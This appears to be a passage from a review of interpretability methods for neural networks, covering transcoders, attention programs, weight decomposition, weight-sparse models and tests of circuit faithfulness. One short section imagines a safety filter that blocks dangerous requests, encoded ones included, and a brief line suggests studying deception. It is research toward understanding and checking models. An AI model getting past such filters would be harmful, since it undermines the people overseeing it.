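Lin and colleagues tested features by altering them inside the original network. In one position White could give checkmate in one move, but Leela gave that move a probability of only 29%. Removing the feature that detects White's pawn on g2 raised this to 91%, and taking the real pawn off the board raised it to 92%. The similar results are good evidence that they interpreted the feature correctly, but they don't show how well Leela would play with all its layers replaced.

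### A simpler stand-in and what transcoders learn

A transcoder may not be the best replacement for an MLP. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) kept only the original MLP's most active neurons for each token and set the rest to zero. This alone worked badly, as Ameisen and colleagues had also found. When they added one trained matrix per layer to correct the output, the whole model's predictions diverged less from the original's than with transcoders, even though each layer's output was further from the original layer's. The pattern held across Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. One likely reason is that they trained the matrices partly to reduce that divergence, while the usual transcoder loss rewards only reconstruction.

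Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons. In the later layers of Google's Gemma 3 models, these copies made up 58% of feature activations in the smallest model and 83% in the largest. There is weaker evidence that the other features describe the original MLP. At one layer of the 4-billion-parameter model, they compared how the transcoder and the MLP respond to small changes in their input. The similarity was about 0.3 for all features, about the same for the neuron copies alone, and about 0.05 for the rest. When they trained transcoders with a million features twice from different random starts, only about 22,000 features appeared in both runs.

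This complicates the view that single neurons are the wrong units of analysis, at least when the neurons are most active, though they still respond to unrelated things when less active. Transcoders also represent some concepts that neurons don't. For common two-word phrases, the best-matching transcoder feature responded most strongly to the phrase itself 76% of the time, while the best-matching neuron almost never did. It is less clear whether the original model uses those extra features. Weight decomposition avoids part of this problem because it splits the original model's weights instead of training a substitute for them.

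### How errors pass from one layer to the next

Write $h_\ell$ for the original's residual stream at layer $\ell$, $\hat{h}_\ell$ for the replacement's, and $e_\ell$ for the difference. If $F_\ell$ is the original MLP and $G_\ell$ its stand-in, then, ignoring attention,

$$e_{\ell+1} = e_\ell + \big[F_\ell(\hat{h}_\ell) - F_\ell(h_\ell)\big] + \big[G_\ell(\hat{h}_\ell) - F_\ell(\hat{h}_\ell)\big]$$

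The existing error $e_\ell$ stays in the stream because layers only add to the stream. The first bracket is the change this error would cause in the original layer's output. The second bracket is the error the stand-in itself adds, given an input that earlier stand-ins have altered.

A layer-by-layer score measures the size of $G_\ell(h_\ell) - F_\ell(h_\ell)$, the error of each stand-in on the original model's activations. This is an easier test than full replacement because the stand-ins were trained on such activations. In the full replacement, every stand-in after the first receives activations that the original never produced, and its errors on them can be much larger.

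Small errors can also grow from layer to layer. Suppose each sparse replacement adds an error of at most $\delta$, and each layer magnifies the error it receives by at most 20%. After 18 layers the total could reach about 128$\delta$, compared with 18$\delta$ without magnification. The actual total may be lower, since errors can partly cancel. Attention can add to the problem, because a small error in a query or key can change which token a head copies from.

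The measured results are consistent with errors adding up across layers. In the 18-layer model, the average reconstruction error was about 11.5%, but half the next tokens were wrong. If the errors were independent, a 4% chance of changing the answer at each of the 17 replaced MLP layers would be enough to cause this. In the image generator, individual transcoders missed at most about 1% of the variation in the layers that process text, and between 4% and 30% in those that process the image.

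Layer scores can rank replacements in the wrong order, as they did when Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with transcoders. Squared error measures how large a mistake is, not how it affects the output. A large error is harmless if it lies in a direction that later layers don't use, but a small error in the direction that separates "Anna" from "Ben" can change the answer. A replacement model therefore has to be scored as a whole, and none of the whole-model figures here is a worst-case bound.

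### Python programs for attention heads

Most replacement models keep the original model's attention. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) replaced attention patterns with code. For each head, they recorded the attention weights on short children's stories from the TinyStories dataset and gave a summary of the strongest weights to a language model, mainly Claude Sonnet 4. They asked it to write a Python function that computes the full grid of attention weights from the text alone. A simple program might make every token attend to the one before it, and a more complex one might link verbs to their subjects.

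They scored each program by its overlap with the real attention weights $A$, where $\hat{A}$ is the program's prediction:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\min(A_{ij},\hat{A}_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j}\max(A_{ij},\hat{A}_{ij})}$$

Suppose a token gives weight 0.7 to the previous token and 0.3 to the first, and the program gives all its weight to the previous token. The smaller of the two weights at each position add up to 0.7 and the larger to 1.3, so the score is 0.7 / 1.3, or 0.54. The language model then received the program's best and worst examples and could revise it once. Whichever version did better on new text became the program for that head. Producing all 1,664 programs, one for every head in BERT-base, GPT-2 small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B, cost about $150.

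Finally, Hayes and colleagues tried every program on every head. For 96% of heads in GPT-2 and nearly all in TinyLlama, the best match was a program written for some other head. Using the best matches greatly improved the scores, but the result suggests that the program originally written for a head often failed to capture what was particular to it. The main text gives the average for these best matches as 69% for GPT-2 and 74% for TinyLlama, but an appendix gives 61% and 67%.

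The researchers tested the programs by substituting them for attention heads in the three models that predict the next token, starting with the heads that matched best. When they replaced a quarter of the heads (36 in GPT-2, 176 in TinyLlama and 168 in Llama-3B), average *perplexity* rose by as little as 16%. Perplexity is the exponential of the prediction loss, and a value of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. They measured this on TinyStories, the same kind of text they had used to write the programs.

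A 16% rise in perplexity is hard to interpret without knowing the effect of switching the same heads off. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, switching them off raised perplexity more than the programs did at every level tested. In TinyLlama, there was no difference until about a quarter of the heads were replaced or switched off. Hayes and colleagues think the heads that are easiest to match mostly attend to the first token and contribute little, so almost any treatment of them works. The programs do carry information, though, since giving heads a program of the wrong type raised perplexity by more than 1,000% by the time 5–10% of heads had been replaced.

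The results on question answering are weaker evidence. The researchers report that replacing 30–40% of heads did not significantly reduce scores on six multiple-choice benchmarks. But switching the heads off gave nearly the same scores until about half of them were off in GPT-2 and a third in TinyLlama. Each benchmark had only 200 questions, so a difference of a few percentage points could easily be chance.

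The programs depend only on the text, so errors in earlier layers can't disturb their attention patterns. But the patterns also can't respond, as the original ones would, when someone alters the model's internal activity. Although the programs are short, they may be hard to check formally because they can call spaCy, a language-processing library whose grammatical analysis usually comes from a trained neural network. Even a perfect program would explain only where a head gets its information, because the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$, which determine what the head copies, are left unchanged.

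## Decomposing the weights, or training with few of them

Sparse replacements imitate a network's layers with components of another kind, and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) objects to this difference in *functional form*. A transcoder layer is much wider than the MLP it replaces and often uses a different nonlinear function, so it can perform computations that the original layer could not. It also doesn't show which of the original weights perform the computation that a feature describes. That makes it hard to edit those weights with predictable results, or to predict what the original network will do on unfamiliar text.

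One symptom is *feature splitting*, where a transcoder with a larger dictionary can replace one broad feature with several narrow ones or, in the extreme case, with a separate feature for each training example.

Bushnaq and colleagues split a network's trained weights into simple parts. Other researchers train a network that has few weights from the start, so that people can follow its connections directly.

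### Splitting a weight matrix

Bushnaq and colleagues call their method adversarial parameter decomposition. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of *rank-one* matrices plus a remainder:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta$$

Given an input $x$, a rank-one part computes the number $v_c \cdot x$ and adds that multiple of the fixed vector $u_c$ to the output. For example, a matrix that turns $(x_1, x_2)$ into $(2x_1, 3x_2)$ is the sum of one part that doubles the first number and another that triples the second. On the input $(5, 0)$, the second part contributes nothing, so we could halve or delete it without changing the output.

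A matrix can be split into more parts than it has rows or columns, which is necessary if the network stores features in superposition. The parts and $\Delta$ sum exactly to the original matrix because $\Delta$ is defined as whatever the parts leave out, and training pushes $\Delta$ towards zero. Every matrix has infinitely many such splits, so Bushnaq and colleagues look for one in which only a few parts matter on any given token.

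A second network, the *causal importance function*, estimates which parts those are. It takes the original's internal activity as input and gives each part a number $g$ between 0 and 1 at every token. We should be able to remove a part with $g = 0$, wholly or partly, without affecting the model's output, while a part with $g = 1$ has to stay. The function is itself a black box and, going by its published dimensions, has over 500 million weights, about eight times as many as the model it was trained on.

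During training, each part is multiplied by a strength

$$m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c, \qquad 0 \le r_c \le 1$$

A part with importance 1 has full strength whatever $r_c$ is, while a part with importance 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1.

### Why every combination has to work

Bushnaq and colleagues explain that removing all the supposedly unimportant parts together and checking whether the output changes is too weak a test, because the parts' effects can cancel out. Suppose one part adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so both would count as unimportant, although removing either one alone changes the score by 5.

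A split that acts as a lookup table can also pass. For example, with the training inputs "cat", "dog" and "fish", a single weight of 3 can be split into a part of size 3 for each input and a fourth part of size −6, which still add up to 3. If only each input's own part is marked as important, keeping just that part always gives a weight of 3 and the right answer, yet the split has nothing to do with how the network works. The split fails once other combinations of parts have to work too, because keeping the "dog" part switched on for the input "cat" makes the weight 6.

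The stricter rule also makes it possible to combine explanations of single inputs. If one set of parts accounts for the answer on one prompt and another set accounts for the answer on a second, a network containing both sets should answer both prompts correctly.

Nobody can try every combination of strengths, so training samples them in two ways. It draws some at random. It finds others by gradient ascent, a search that repeatedly adjusts the strengths in the direction that does more damage to the output. The full loss has five terms:

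| Loss term | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Random reconstruction | Divergence from the original's output when unimportant parts have random strengths |
| Adversarial reconstruction | The same divergence when the search picks the strengths |
| Importance minimality | The total importance of all parts, $\sum g^p$ |
| Frequency minimality | Parts that are important on many tokens |
| Remainder size | The squared entries of $\Delta$ |

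The frequency term discourages parts that combine two unrelated jobs, for instance one when $v_c \cdot x$ is positive and another when it is negative. If a part's importance values add up to $s$ over a batch, its penalty is proportional to $s \log_2(1+s)$. This expression is about 4,480 for a part that is fully important on 500 tokens, but totals about 3,990 for two parts that are each fully important on 250 tokens, so splitting the part reduces the loss.

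### A test on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices, which hold about 28 million of those parameters, but not its token embeddings. They allowed up to 38,912 parts, and 9,972 were still live (their average importance was above a tiny threshold) at the end of training. On average, 205 parts had any importance at a given token, about 2% of the live ones.

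The decomposition reduces how much an analyst must examine for each token, since those 205 parts contain fewer than 800,000 numbers. But all the live parts together contain somewhere between 15 and 38 million, so the complete description may be no smaller than the matrices it came from.

The next table shows how well the model predicts text when it runs on the parts alone, without the remainder $\Delta$:

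| What runs | Prediction loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant parts at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Every part scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The 82% shows that the parts nearly add up to the original weights. It doesn't show that the split is meaningful, since the made-up split for "cat", "dog" and "fish" adds up perfectly. The 12% is closer to a test of the explanation, because it measures how well the model performs with only the parts that supposedly matter. The two figures differ because of the combined contribution of thousands of parts that the importance function rated at zero, and dropping those parts raises perplexity by about a quarter.

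The low percentages look worse than they are, for two reasons. The model was small but had trained on about 52 billion tokens, so a rise in loss of only 0.01 is equivalent to removing 18% of the compute. Bushnaq and colleagues also chose not to train for the condition in which only the important parts run. They write that a nearly perfect score there would be trivial to get and prove little, as the lookup table illustrates. They compare their 8–27% favourably with the 10% from the one-layer GPT-4 experiment, but warn that the measure may not be comparable across such different models.

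Random strengths show what happens on average. For something closer to the worst case, the researchers ran the adversarial search for longer and longer, letting it change only the parts rated unimportant and requiring the same choice across a batch of 128 texts:

| Search steps | Divergence from the original |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that ignored the text and gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary equal probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. By 160 steps, the search has found a way to weaken "unimportant" parts that makes the model far worse than uniform guessing. A longer search might find a higher divergence, so 40.2 is only a lower bound on the worst case.

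### How much robustness to ask for

Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness than this, but they argue that complete robustness is the wrong goal. In a network with superposition, circuits that aren't in use still add a little noise. Suppose 10,000 unused parts each shift a score by 0.01, half of them up and half down, so that they cancel out. A search that removes the 5,000 downward shifts raises the score by 50, although no single part does anything worth describing.

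Someone who removes parts for a practical reason, such as deleting a model's knowledge of biology, is very unlikely to happen to choose that combination. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore suggest asking for robustness to the removals that people might really make, on the inputs they care about. They have no satisfying answer to how much robustness that is.

This is a sensible standard for editing a model, but it doesn't help much with proof. Anyone who leaves those 10,000 parts out of a translation has to bound their combined effect on every input in the declared domain, because on some rare input most of them might push the output in the same direction.

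The method can also miss backup mechanisms, because its loss rewards explaining the output with as few parts as possible. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) describes a check. If a part has a hidden duplicate among the inactive parts or in the remainder, removing that part should do more damage when only the active parts are running than in the full model. In a toy model built with redundant mechanisms, the decomposition had missed many of them. A decomposition for code using numpy and pandas seemed complete, but there was preliminary evidence that one for CSS had missed some backup mechanisms.

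### Attention, brackets and an edit by hand

The same method works on attention layers, where transcoders have struggled. Once the query and key matrices are split, the match score between positions $i$ and $j$ becomes a sum over pairs of parts. Leaving out the remainder and the adjustment for distance between tokens, it is

$$q_i \cdot k_j = \sum_{c,\,c'} (v_c \cdot x_i)\,(u_c \cdot u'_{c'})\,(v'_{c'} \cdot x_j)$$

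where the symbols with a prime belong to the key matrix. In the test model, one query part responds to verbs such as "is" and one key part responds to "it". Together they form a detector for phrases like "it is". Most attention parts are spread over several heads, which suggests that single heads are the wrong units for describing this model.

A bracket example shows how much the choice of test matters. After "< u , v" the model gives ">" a probability of 55%. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for a small set of parts that predicts ">" with everything else switched off. They found one with 14 parts, but it failed completely under adversarial strengths. A search that included adversarial strengths kept 158 parts.

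They then removed the output of attention layer 1, the first after the embedding-level attention layer, from the larger set. With all other parts off, the probability of ">" stayed near 100%, so an analyst would conclude that this layer doesn't matter here. In the original model, the same removal cut the probability from 55% to 1.5%.

The resulting graphs record how strongly one part of the model influences another on a particular prompt. They are not yet translations that can replace the model because, as Bushnaq and colleagues point out, nobody can compute the model's output from a graph alone.

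Because the parts are made of the model's own weights, people can edit them directly. The researchers found a part that responds to the first character of emoticons and changed its output vector so that the model would complete them as surprised faces, like ":o". This worked, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same change with fewer side effects. Fine-tuning on ten examples disturbed the model's output on unrelated text more than the manual edit did. The researchers had chosen this task because the model seemed to have parts devoted to it.

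### The comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLPs in the model, once with weight parts and once with transcoders. For the same number of active units, the weight parts raised the prediction loss less than the transcoders did, under each of three ways of counting units. But the comparison was uneven, because they trained the weight parts to match the model's final output, while they trained the transcoders, as is usual, to match each layer's output.

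When they trained transcoders on the final output as well, the clear lead disappeared. What mattered then was whether each transcoder received the original's activity or activity already altered by earlier transcoders. These are the increases in loss for per-layer transcoders and for weight parts:

| Stand-in | Tested on altered activity | Tested on original activity |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on altered activity | 0.32 at best | 1.6–2.2 |
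| Transcoders trained on original activity | 2.9–3.5 | 0.18 at best |
| Weight parts | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

The best transcoders match or beat the weight parts under the condition they were trained for, but do several times worse under the other condition. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that transcoders trained on altered activity learn to compensate for each other's errors instead of imitating each MLP. If so, transcoders can match the network's final outputs well even when they match every layer poorly.

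Weight parts also seem to avoid feature splitting. When the researchers varied the number of available parts eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas the number of transcoder features in use grew roughly in proportion to the dictionary's size.

But separate training runs don't find the same parts. The vectors $u$ and $v$ averaged a cosine similarity of about 0.5 with their best match in another run, and whole rank-one parts averaged only 0.28. For transcoders trained in the usual way, the similarity between feature output vectors was 0.6 to 0.8. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that many equally faithful decompositions may exist, which would fit the many valid circuits that Méloux and colleagues counted in tiny networks.

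### Training with most weights at zero

A network with few connections needs no decomposition. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. They kept all the weights at first and gradually reduced the number, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

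When a network is trained with few nonzero weights, each neuron has only a few connections, which discourages spreading one concept over many neurons. Ameisen and colleagues found large weights between transcoder features that are never active together. The post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, by one of the OpenAI researchers, describes the absence of such interference weights as the big advantage of sparse training, which leaves most pairs of units unconnected.

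Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing code, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they searched for the smallest circuit that still reached a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right answer, when they froze everything outside the circuit at its average value. Circuits in the sparse model had about a sixteenth as many connections as circuits in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. Freezing only the circuit badly damaged performance on the task.

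The circuit for closing strings has nine connections. In the first MLP, one neuron is positive after any opening quotation mark, and another is positive after a double mark and negative after a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron as its key and the second as its value, so the final token attends to the opening mark and copies its type. Circuits this small are natural candidates for checking with a solver.

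A second circuit determines whether to close a list with "]" or "]]". One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and another checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. This method should fail on long lists. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give 0.05, less than a single bracket among 10. The full sparse model and dense models of similar ability did make this mistake on long nested lists. The bracket network that Huang and colleagues decompiled avoids the problem by comparing its averages with the share of the start marker.

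Predicting a failure on inputs not used to find the circuit is strong evidence that the description is right. But the description covers only part of what these components do. The string circuit uses nine of the 41 connections between its four main components and the rest of the network. In the bracket circuit, six channels have 283 such connections, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace that circuit without examples of the task.

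### The price of sparsity

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as dense models of the same ability. This is partly because the fastest circuits on a graphics chip multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form blocks. On Nvidia's H100, those circuits perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Gao and colleagues think better software would help, but they think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

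At a fixed size, removing more weights makes a model easier to interpret and worse at predicting code. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both interpretability and prediction. But Gao and colleagues found it difficult to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability.

### Small circuits that mislead

*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the experiment on models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense one on two of three tasks, and the result on the third was weaker and less consistent. Drori then pruned a sparse model for a nonsense task, in which the model should predict "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. A circuit of about 30 nodes got this right more than 95% of the time. The real task, choosing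 "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes.

Another task used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". The two people in the pruning examples always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by using the second name to predict the opposite pronoun. Many of the circuits that pruning found did this, and they failed almost completely when both people had the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% on those same-gender sentences, so it must have been using the first name.

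Drori removed nodes by setting them to zero instead of to their average, which gives smaller but perhaps less faithful circuits. Drori blames the pruning method and leaves open whether sparse training is a good idea. But the comparison that gave a factor of 16 also relies on pruning, and nobody has yet shown that its result holds under a stricter test of faithfulness. Pruning removes everything outside the circuit at once, which is the test that Bushnaq and colleagues rejected for weight parts. A commenter on Drori's post reports similar problems with pruned graphs from parameter decomposition and recommends random or adversarial removals there too.

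### Bridges to a dense model

Interpreting a sparse model doesn't explain the dense models that people use. Gao and colleagues therefore trained a sparse model together with *bridges*, which convert activity between it and an existing dense model. Before each attention or MLP layer, an encoder $e_i$ converts the dense model's activity $h_i$ into activity for the sparse model, and a decoder $d_i$ converts the sparse model's activity $s_i$ into activity for the dense model.

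Training rewards accurate conversion. It also runs hybrids that start in one model and finish in the other, and compares their output with the dense model's output $y$:

$$\sum_i D\big(y \,\|\, S_{\ge i}(e_i(h_i))\big) + D\big(y \,\|\, F_{\ge i}(d_i(s_i))\big)$$

Here $S_{\ge i}$ and $F_{\ge i}$ are the remaining layers of the sparse and dense models, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The second term closely resembles the prefix replaceability axiom of Palumbo and colleagues, with the decoder in the role of $\gamma$. A model with $L$ layers has $2^L$ possible mixtures of sparse and dense layers, but training covers only those that switch between sparse and dense once.

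Gao and colleagues tested bridges on a four-layer dense model. They changed the sparse model's channel for quotation-mark type from "double" to "single" and passed the change through the bridge. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. A similar change had a weaker effect, making the dense model treat "return True" more like "while True", which is followed by a colon.

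These results suggest that the two models represent some of the same information in ways that the bridge can match, but they don't establish that the dense model processes it with the same circuit. A bridged sparse model is also a separate network trained to imitate the original, although it keeps the layout of a transformer. To save computation, Gao and colleagues suggest training one on a narrow but important range of behaviour, such as deception.

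### Can a single weight be explained?

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a nonzero weight has one describable use across all of a model's training text. They set an MLP weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short Python functions to describe those places.

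To score a function, they switched the weight off at every position except those where the function returned "true". Suppose that removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.010. If keeping it only at those positions leaves a rise of 0.001, the function recovers 90% of the effect. They also ran the reverse test, keeping the weight only where the function returned "false", which should recover almost nothing. A weight counted as interpretable if its function recovered at least 75% of the effect, the reverse test recovered at most 25%, and the function returned "true" at no more than half of all positions.

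The last column below counts only weights whose functions reliably passed across ten further samples of text:

| Model | Passed on the text used to write the function | Passed reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37% | 15% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12% | 0.4% |

Most of the dense models' apparent success was overfitting. About a quarter of the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models passed reliably. The models ranked in the same order whichever of four language models wrote the functions, although the pass rates varied by up to 30 percentage points.

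One weight in the sparse code model matters almost only at the words "import" and "from". Nine weights feed a neuron that responds to numbers, and several of them specialise in one-, two- or three-digit numbers. Most successful functions look for particular tokens. None kept track of anything over a longer stretch of text, such as whether a string is still open, so weights with that kind of role would have counted as failures. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim stress that their functions identify when a weight matters, but not what it computes.

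## Testing for behaviour the translation has lost

Researchers usually score a translation on the same kind of input they used to build it, which is the easiest test to pass. A more thorough search for lost behaviour starts once they have decided what counts as a disagreement and stopped adjusting the translation. It has five steps:

1. Compare the original and the translation on new inputs from the same source.
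2. Compare them on inputs that differ systematically, such as longer lists, deeper nesting or another programming language.
3. Test many examples of each rare kind of input.
4. Search deliberately for inputs on which the two disagree.
5. Sort the disagreements by what the translation left out.

Each step can find faults that the earlier ones miss. The drifting parity network, for example, passes any test on strings of twenty bits but fails on 501 zeros. Sentences can vary in more ways than strings of bits. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) takes circuits found on one version of the name-completion task and tests them on other versions, such as passive sentences and sentences about three people.

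Researchers can deliberately search for inputs on which the translation and the original network disagree. One way is to compare two rival translations and test the network on inputs where they differ, as Weiss and colleagues did with automata. They can also follow gradients, or reword prompts without changing their meaning. If researchers use the disagreements to repair the translation, they need new inputs for the next test, because the repaired version may match the original on the old inputs even if the underlying fault remains.

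### What random inputs can rule out

Suppose the translation disagrees with the original on a fraction $p$ of the inputs from some source. The chance that $n$ independent random inputs show no disagreement is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% confidence limit mentioned earlier:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If 1,000 random inputs produce no disagreement, the upper limit on the disagreement rate is therefore about 0.3%. At that rate, a system that answers ten million requests a day could still produce about 30,000 disagreements daily. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes about three million random inputs without a disagreement.

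The limit applies to the source as a whole and is much weaker for any particular kind of input. If 1% of inputs contain nested quotations, a sample of 1,000 includes about ten of them, and ten matches only put the disagreement rate on nested quotations below 26%. Testing 1,000 nested quotations directly would lower that limit to 0.3% if they all matched.

The sample alone gives no information about other distributions. If we know that a new source produces no input more than $w$ times as often as the old one, its disagreement rate is at most $w$ times the old rate, so with $w = 10$ a limit of 0.3% becomes 3%. If the new source includes inputs that the old one never produces, no such $w$ exists and the sample gives no limit. A deliberate search that finds no disagreement doesn't give a limit either, because the search may have been weak.

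### Inputs that the original gets wrong

Inputs that the original gets wrong are also worth testing separately. On the name-completion task, GPT-2 small got 225 of 26,000 test prompts wrong, so a circuit could miss all of those errors and still have a match accuracy above 99%. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, measured agreement on right and wrong answers separately. A well-known circuit of 26 attention heads, which earlier researchers had found by hand, agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right but only 15.2% of those it got wrong. Choosing between the two possible names at random would have reproduced about half the errors, but the circuit reproduced fewer because it usually gave the correct name.

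In the same kind of test, one of three automatically found circuits reproduced 41.7% of errors, but the other two only 11–12%. Zhang and colleagues then searched for heads to add to the hand-made circuit, treating each head at each position in the sentence as a separate candidate. Adding 63 of the 3,574 candidates raised agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% on new prompts, and lowered agreement on right answers by only 0.41 percentage points. Random additions of similar size did less well, as did shifting all the scores towards the wrong name. Most of the missing errors therefore came from particular heads the circuit had left out.

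The result of such a test also depends on what replaces the activity outside the circuit. The 15.2% figure comes from fixing that activity at its average values. When Zhang and colleagues replaced it with activity from other prompts, the same circuit reproduced 40.6% of errors, but its agreement on right answers fell to 91.2%.

The choice of what replaces the activity outside a circuit can even change which of two circuits appears more faithful. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares circuits of equal size whose behaviour on new inputs is already known. On a task about comparing years, the faithfulness score was higher for the worse circuit 4.4% of the time when the replacement was activity from other inputs, and 53.4% of the time when it was zeros.

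### Simplified networks on unfamiliar brackets

The most direct study of systematically different inputs is *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* by Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024). They trained two-layer transformers to predict which bracket closes next in balanced sequences, with 20 bracket types nested up to ten deep. They scored the models on closing brackets at least ten positions after their opening brackets.

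Each layer had one attention head. The first layer appears to work out how deeply nested each position is. The second layer's head then looks for the most recent opening bracket at the current depth, which is the one to close. To describe how this head finds its target, Friedman and colleagues simplified it in three ways:

- They used singular value decomposition (SVD) to find the directions in which the head's keys and queries vary most, and kept only the first few.
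- They sorted the keys and the queries into clusters and replaced each one with the centre of its cluster.
- They replaced the attention pattern with *one-hot attention*, which gives all the weight to the highest-scoring position.

They fitted the directions and clusters to 1,000 training sequences, while one-hot attention needs no data. They then ran each simplified network on test sets of 20,000 sequences. Two sequences have the same structure if their opening and closing brackets come in the same order, regardless of bracket type, as in "([])" and "{()}".

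| Test sequences | Accuracy of the original | Keys and queries cut from 32 dimensions to four | One-hot attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar structures, new bracket types | 100% | Same prediction almost every time | Close match |
| New structures | Nearly 100% | Considerably different | Close match |
| Nested more than ten deep | About 75% | Considerably different | Slightly more accurate than the original |

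Reducing this head to four dimensions causes errors on new structures that tests on familiar structures would miss. On new structures, the simplified heads often attended to a bracket too early in the sequence, an even number of positions from the right one. Four dimensions seem to capture coarse information, such as whether the depth is odd or even, but lose the finer differences between depths. Clustering caused a similar loss. Even with eight dimensions, the simplified network failed on some brackets at depths 11 and 12 that the original handled correctly.

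One-hot attention helped on deep sequences because the original network often gives the most weight to the correct bracket but still gets the answer wrong. Suppose it gives a weight of 0.4 to the correct "(" and 0.15 to each of four "[" brackets. The square brackets together outweigh the round one, 0.6 to 0.4, so the network may predict "]". One-hot attention ignores the four smaller weights, so the prediction is ")".

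### The same test on computer code

Friedman and colleagues also trained larger transformers, with four layers and four attention heads per layer, to predict the next character in Java functions. They used SVD to simplify one head at a time and looked only at characters the original model predicted correctly. The simplified models matched the original more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go, which were not in the training data.

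The difference was small for spaces and keywords, which depend mostly on nearby text, and larger for closing brackets and repeated names. Cutting one head from 64 dimensions to 16 caused the worst loss. When predicting words that had appeared earlier in the function, the network with the reduced head matched the original on 75% of characters in Java and as few as 61% in another language. The head appears to be part of an induction head, the copying mechanism that Huang and colleagues recovered as a five-line program.

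Friedman and colleagues offer two explanations. The directions and clusters were fitted to training data, so using more varied data might help. Alternatively, some features may matter for unfamiliar inputs but account for little of the variation in activity. A method that keeps the largest variations would then discard those features, even if the data included every relevant case.

Unfamiliar inputs don't always reveal a loss. The simplified model matched the original no worse on Java functions with deeper nesting, perhaps because human-written code contains other clues about which bracket comes next. In another experiment, networks translated instructions such as "turn thrice" into commands. Simplifying these networks caused no extra disagreement with the originals on new combinations containing a verb they had seen only on its own, and a small amount on longer sequences. All the networks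 were small, and Friedman and colleagues simplified only one component at a time. They expect that simplifying a whole circuit could cause larger losses.

### Why both directions matter

Suppose the original network is a filter that should block dangerous requests, including encoded ones. If it can decode messages written backwards but the translation can't, a researcher studying the translation will underestimate what the filter can do. If the translation blocks every dangerous request but the original lets some through, a proof that the translation is safe gives false reassurance about the original.

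A translation can perform better than the original network and still describe it poorly. *Certified Circuits* (2026), which presents a method for finding circuits with stability guarantees, reports 95% accuracy for its circuits in an image-recognition network and 78% for the full network. If both figures cover the same images, the circuits and the network must differ on at least 17% of them. The higher accuracy may be useful to someone who wants a better classifier, but the disagreement counts against the circuits as descriptions of the network. Match accuracy doesn't show which system was right when the two disagree, so testers should record that too.

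### What sparse autoencoder errors contain

With sparse autoencoders, researchers can directly examine what is lost, because the error is the original activity $x$ minus its reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, asked how much of this error a linear function of $x$ could predict. If the autoencoder has simply failed to learn some features, a linear function should predict most of the error. For example, if activity has three coordinates and the dictionary has no feature for the third, the activity (2, 0, 5) leaves the error (0, 0, 5). Setting the first two coordinates to zero is a linear function of the activity, and it gives exactly this error.

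Linear predictors were fitted to 150,000 activity vectors from Google's Gemma 2 models and Meta's Llama 3.1, then tested on 97,000 others. They explained between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error vectors, depending on the autoencoder. They predicted the size of each error better, explaining 70–95% of the variation in its squared length. Large autoencoders also tended to do badly on the same tokens as small ones.

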